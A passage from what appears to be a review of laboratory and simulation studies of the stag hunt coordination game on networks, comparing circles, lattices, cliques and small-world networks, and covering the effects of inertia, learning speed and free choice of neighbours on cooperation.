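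On the circle, 81 percent of choices were best responses to the previous round, compared with 86 percent when players interacted with the whole group. The 81 percent is high, but a player surrounded by stag hunters can best-respond just by continuing to hunt stag. Boun My and colleagues suggest that some people hunted stag repeatedly to persuade their neighbours, and persuading two people seems easier than persuading seven.

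### The circle against the lattice

Berninghaus and colleagues' last two treatments differed only in the shape of the network. Sixteen players each had four neighbours, either two on each side of a circle or the four adjacent squares of a four-by-four lattice with joined edges. The instructions were identical and mentioned neither shape. Players chose stag in 66 percent of decisions on the circle and 39 percent on the lattice, a statistically significant difference.

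Best-response theory would, if anything, suggest the reverse. In both arrangements, a player does best to hunt stag only if at least three of their four neighbours do. Three adjacent hare hunters are enough to spread hare hunting around the whole circle, whereas a block of hare hunters on the lattice can stop growing once it forms a rectangle, leaving a mixture of stag and hare hunters. No group of participants on the lattice settled into such a mixture.

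Berninghaus and colleagues attributed the difference to how often neighbours changed their actions. Players changed their action in 14 percent of rounds on the lattice and 11 percent on the circle, and those whose neighbours had changed more often were more likely to choose hare. To check that the shape alone could cause this, they simulated players who followed the same rule on both structures, in which the chance of choosing hare depended only on how many neighbours had just chosen it. The simulated players changed their action in 27 percent of rounds on the circle and 50 percent on the lattice.

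The lattice figure can be explained by colouring the squares like a chessboard, so that every player's neighbours stand on the other colour. When everyone revises at once, each colour responds to the other, so a pattern with stag on black and hare on white tends to swap colours each round. On the circle, adjacent players share neighbours and so receive similar information. Real players repeated their previous action more often than simulated ones did, which damped the swapping.

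The circle is also the more clustered of the two networks. Clustering helped stag in the simulations of imitators too, but the players in this experiment couldn't see their neighbours' earnings, so they couldn't imitate successful stag hunters. If Berninghaus and colleagues' explanation is right, clustering helped these players by making their neighbours' choices steadier.

The number of neighbours had less effect. Circles with two and four neighbours had similar shares of stag hunters after the first few rounds. But the circle with four neighbours also had twice as many players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of neighbours.

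### Small worlds and cliques

Later experiments used less regular networks. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found that players tended to choose stag on all three kinds of network, and significantly more often on the small-world ones. Antonioni and colleagues report that each network had 18 players with four neighbours on average, and that a run lasted about 80 rounds. They consider the differences between networks small and doubt their statistical significance. The evidence comes from only ten runs.

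Antonioni and colleagues designed their own experiment to make an effect of network structure as likely as possible. They simulated best responders to find games in which play would differ most between the two networks, and chose payoffs of R = 5, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 3, for which q* is 2/3. Both networks linked each of 20 players to five neighbours. One was random, with a clustering coefficient of 0.15. The other, with a clustering coefficient of 0.6, consisted of four cliques of five players who were all linked to each other, with one outside link per player. A clique of stag hunters is 0.8-cohesive, so under best response it can keep hunting stag even if everyone else hunts hare.

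Eighty students played in four sessions. Each session used two random and two cliquish networks, with 30 rounds on each network. In simulations where players best responded and 85 percent started with stag, stag ended up about 31 percentage points more common on the cliquish network than on the random one. Among the students, stag was slightly more common on the random network, but the difference was not significant. More than 80 percent of them chose stag in the first round, and nearly all did soon afterwards.

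The size of the predicted gap is uncertain because two of the article's results are hard to reconcile. Best responders on the random network mostly reach all hare when they start with 85 percent stag, but elsewhere in the article they reach all stag in 92 percent of simulations that start with 80 percent stag.

The students' choices give a clearer reason for the result. A best responder in this game hunts stag if and only if at least four of its five neighbours do. The students instead became gradually more likely to hunt stag as more neighbours did. Reaching the threshold of four raised that probability by only 7 to 9 percentage points, while having hunted stag in the previous round raised it by 50 to 57. When Antonioni and colleagues simulated players who followed the rule estimated from these choices instead of best response, the difference between the two networks disappeared.

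Cliques had some effect, as two of the eight cliquish networks ended with stable stag cliques beside stable hare cliques, the kind of mixture that Morris's cohesion condition allows. But three quarters of all cliques ended with every member hunting stag.

Network shape may matter more when people prefer different actions. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2019), 240 people played a game in which neighbours gain by choosing the same action but disagree about which one is better. Computer models predicted their behaviour better on less random networks.

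People with identical interests can also fail to agree because they have different information. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave people noisy clues about which action was correct and let them learn only from those near them. Agreement on the correct action was lower in larger networks with fewer local connections and an uneven distribution of clues, where small pockets of people held on to the wrong answer. These people were mistaken about which action was right, whereas someone who hunts hare in a stag hunt may know that everyone would be better off if all hunted stag.

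### Group size, time and visible payoffs

The laboratory networks are much smaller than the lattices in the simulations. On a four-by-four lattice with joined edges, a three-by-three block leaves only seven players outside it, so there is no room to watch a compact group grow. The statistics are also limited. Because players influence each other, each group counts as one independent observation, and most treatments have four to eight groups.

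The high starting share of stag also limits what Antonioni and colleagues' experiment can show. Their students began above 80 percent stag, well over the threshold of 0.67, so a well-mixed population would have reached all stag too. The experiment could therefore show a network reducing cooperation, but could hardly show one producing cooperation that would otherwise fail. Berninghaus and colleagues' 16-player groups are more informative because they began near an even split, below the threshold of q* = 0.7, and the circle still raised stag hunting to 66 percent.

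Twenty rounds are enough to test best response without mistakes on a small ring, but testing the long-run predictions may take far more. Even so, Boun My and colleagues calculated that whole groups with q* = 0.80 should reach hare within 50 rounds if people err at least 3 percent of the time, but only two of their four groups did.

Imitation has had no comparable test. Berninghaus et al. and Antonioni et al. hid the neighbours' payoffs, and players couldn't work them out without seeing their neighbours' other partners. Antonioni et al. describe the circle data of Boun My et al. as fitting an imitation rule better than best response. But Boun My et al. rule out imitation of successful players in their 2006 article, because their subjects saw only their current partner's payoff and knew too little about the rest.

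Inertia, the tendency to repeat one's last action, appears in both sets of choice data and resembles slow learning. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates pairs who don't know the payoffs and adjust their chance of hunting stag based on what they earn. When a shared stag was worth four hares, about half of the fastest learners ended up hunting stag, compared with about 90 percent of pairs in which both learned at a tenth of that speed. Slow learners had time to try stag together before they could settle on hare. People in the network experiments knew the payoffs, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that reluctance to adjust need not hurt cooperation.

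### Choosing neighbours

All these experiments assigned people their neighbours. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let people choose theirs, in a game where a player's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the neighbourhood. Large groups usually fail to coordinate in such games, but *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* reports that free choice led to fully efficient coordination and raised welfare by about 50 percent.

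The mechanism was that people who chose high effort cut their links to those who chose low effort, and the excluded players responded by raising their effort. Exclusion worked even when it did not lower the excluded player's payoff, and also in much larger groups.

The same three researchers found in *Free Neighborhood Choice Boosts Socially Optimal Outcomes in Stag-Hunt Coordination Problem* that the benefit of choosing neighbours extends to the stag hunt. They started from the premise that people in fixed neighbourhoods mostly converge on the inefficient outcome. This happened on the lowest-payoff circle and the four-by-four lattice, but not on the average-payoff circles, in Cassar's networks or among the students in Lausanne who played Antonioni and colleagues' game. The gain from choosing neighbours therefore depends on how badly people would have done with the neighbours they were given.
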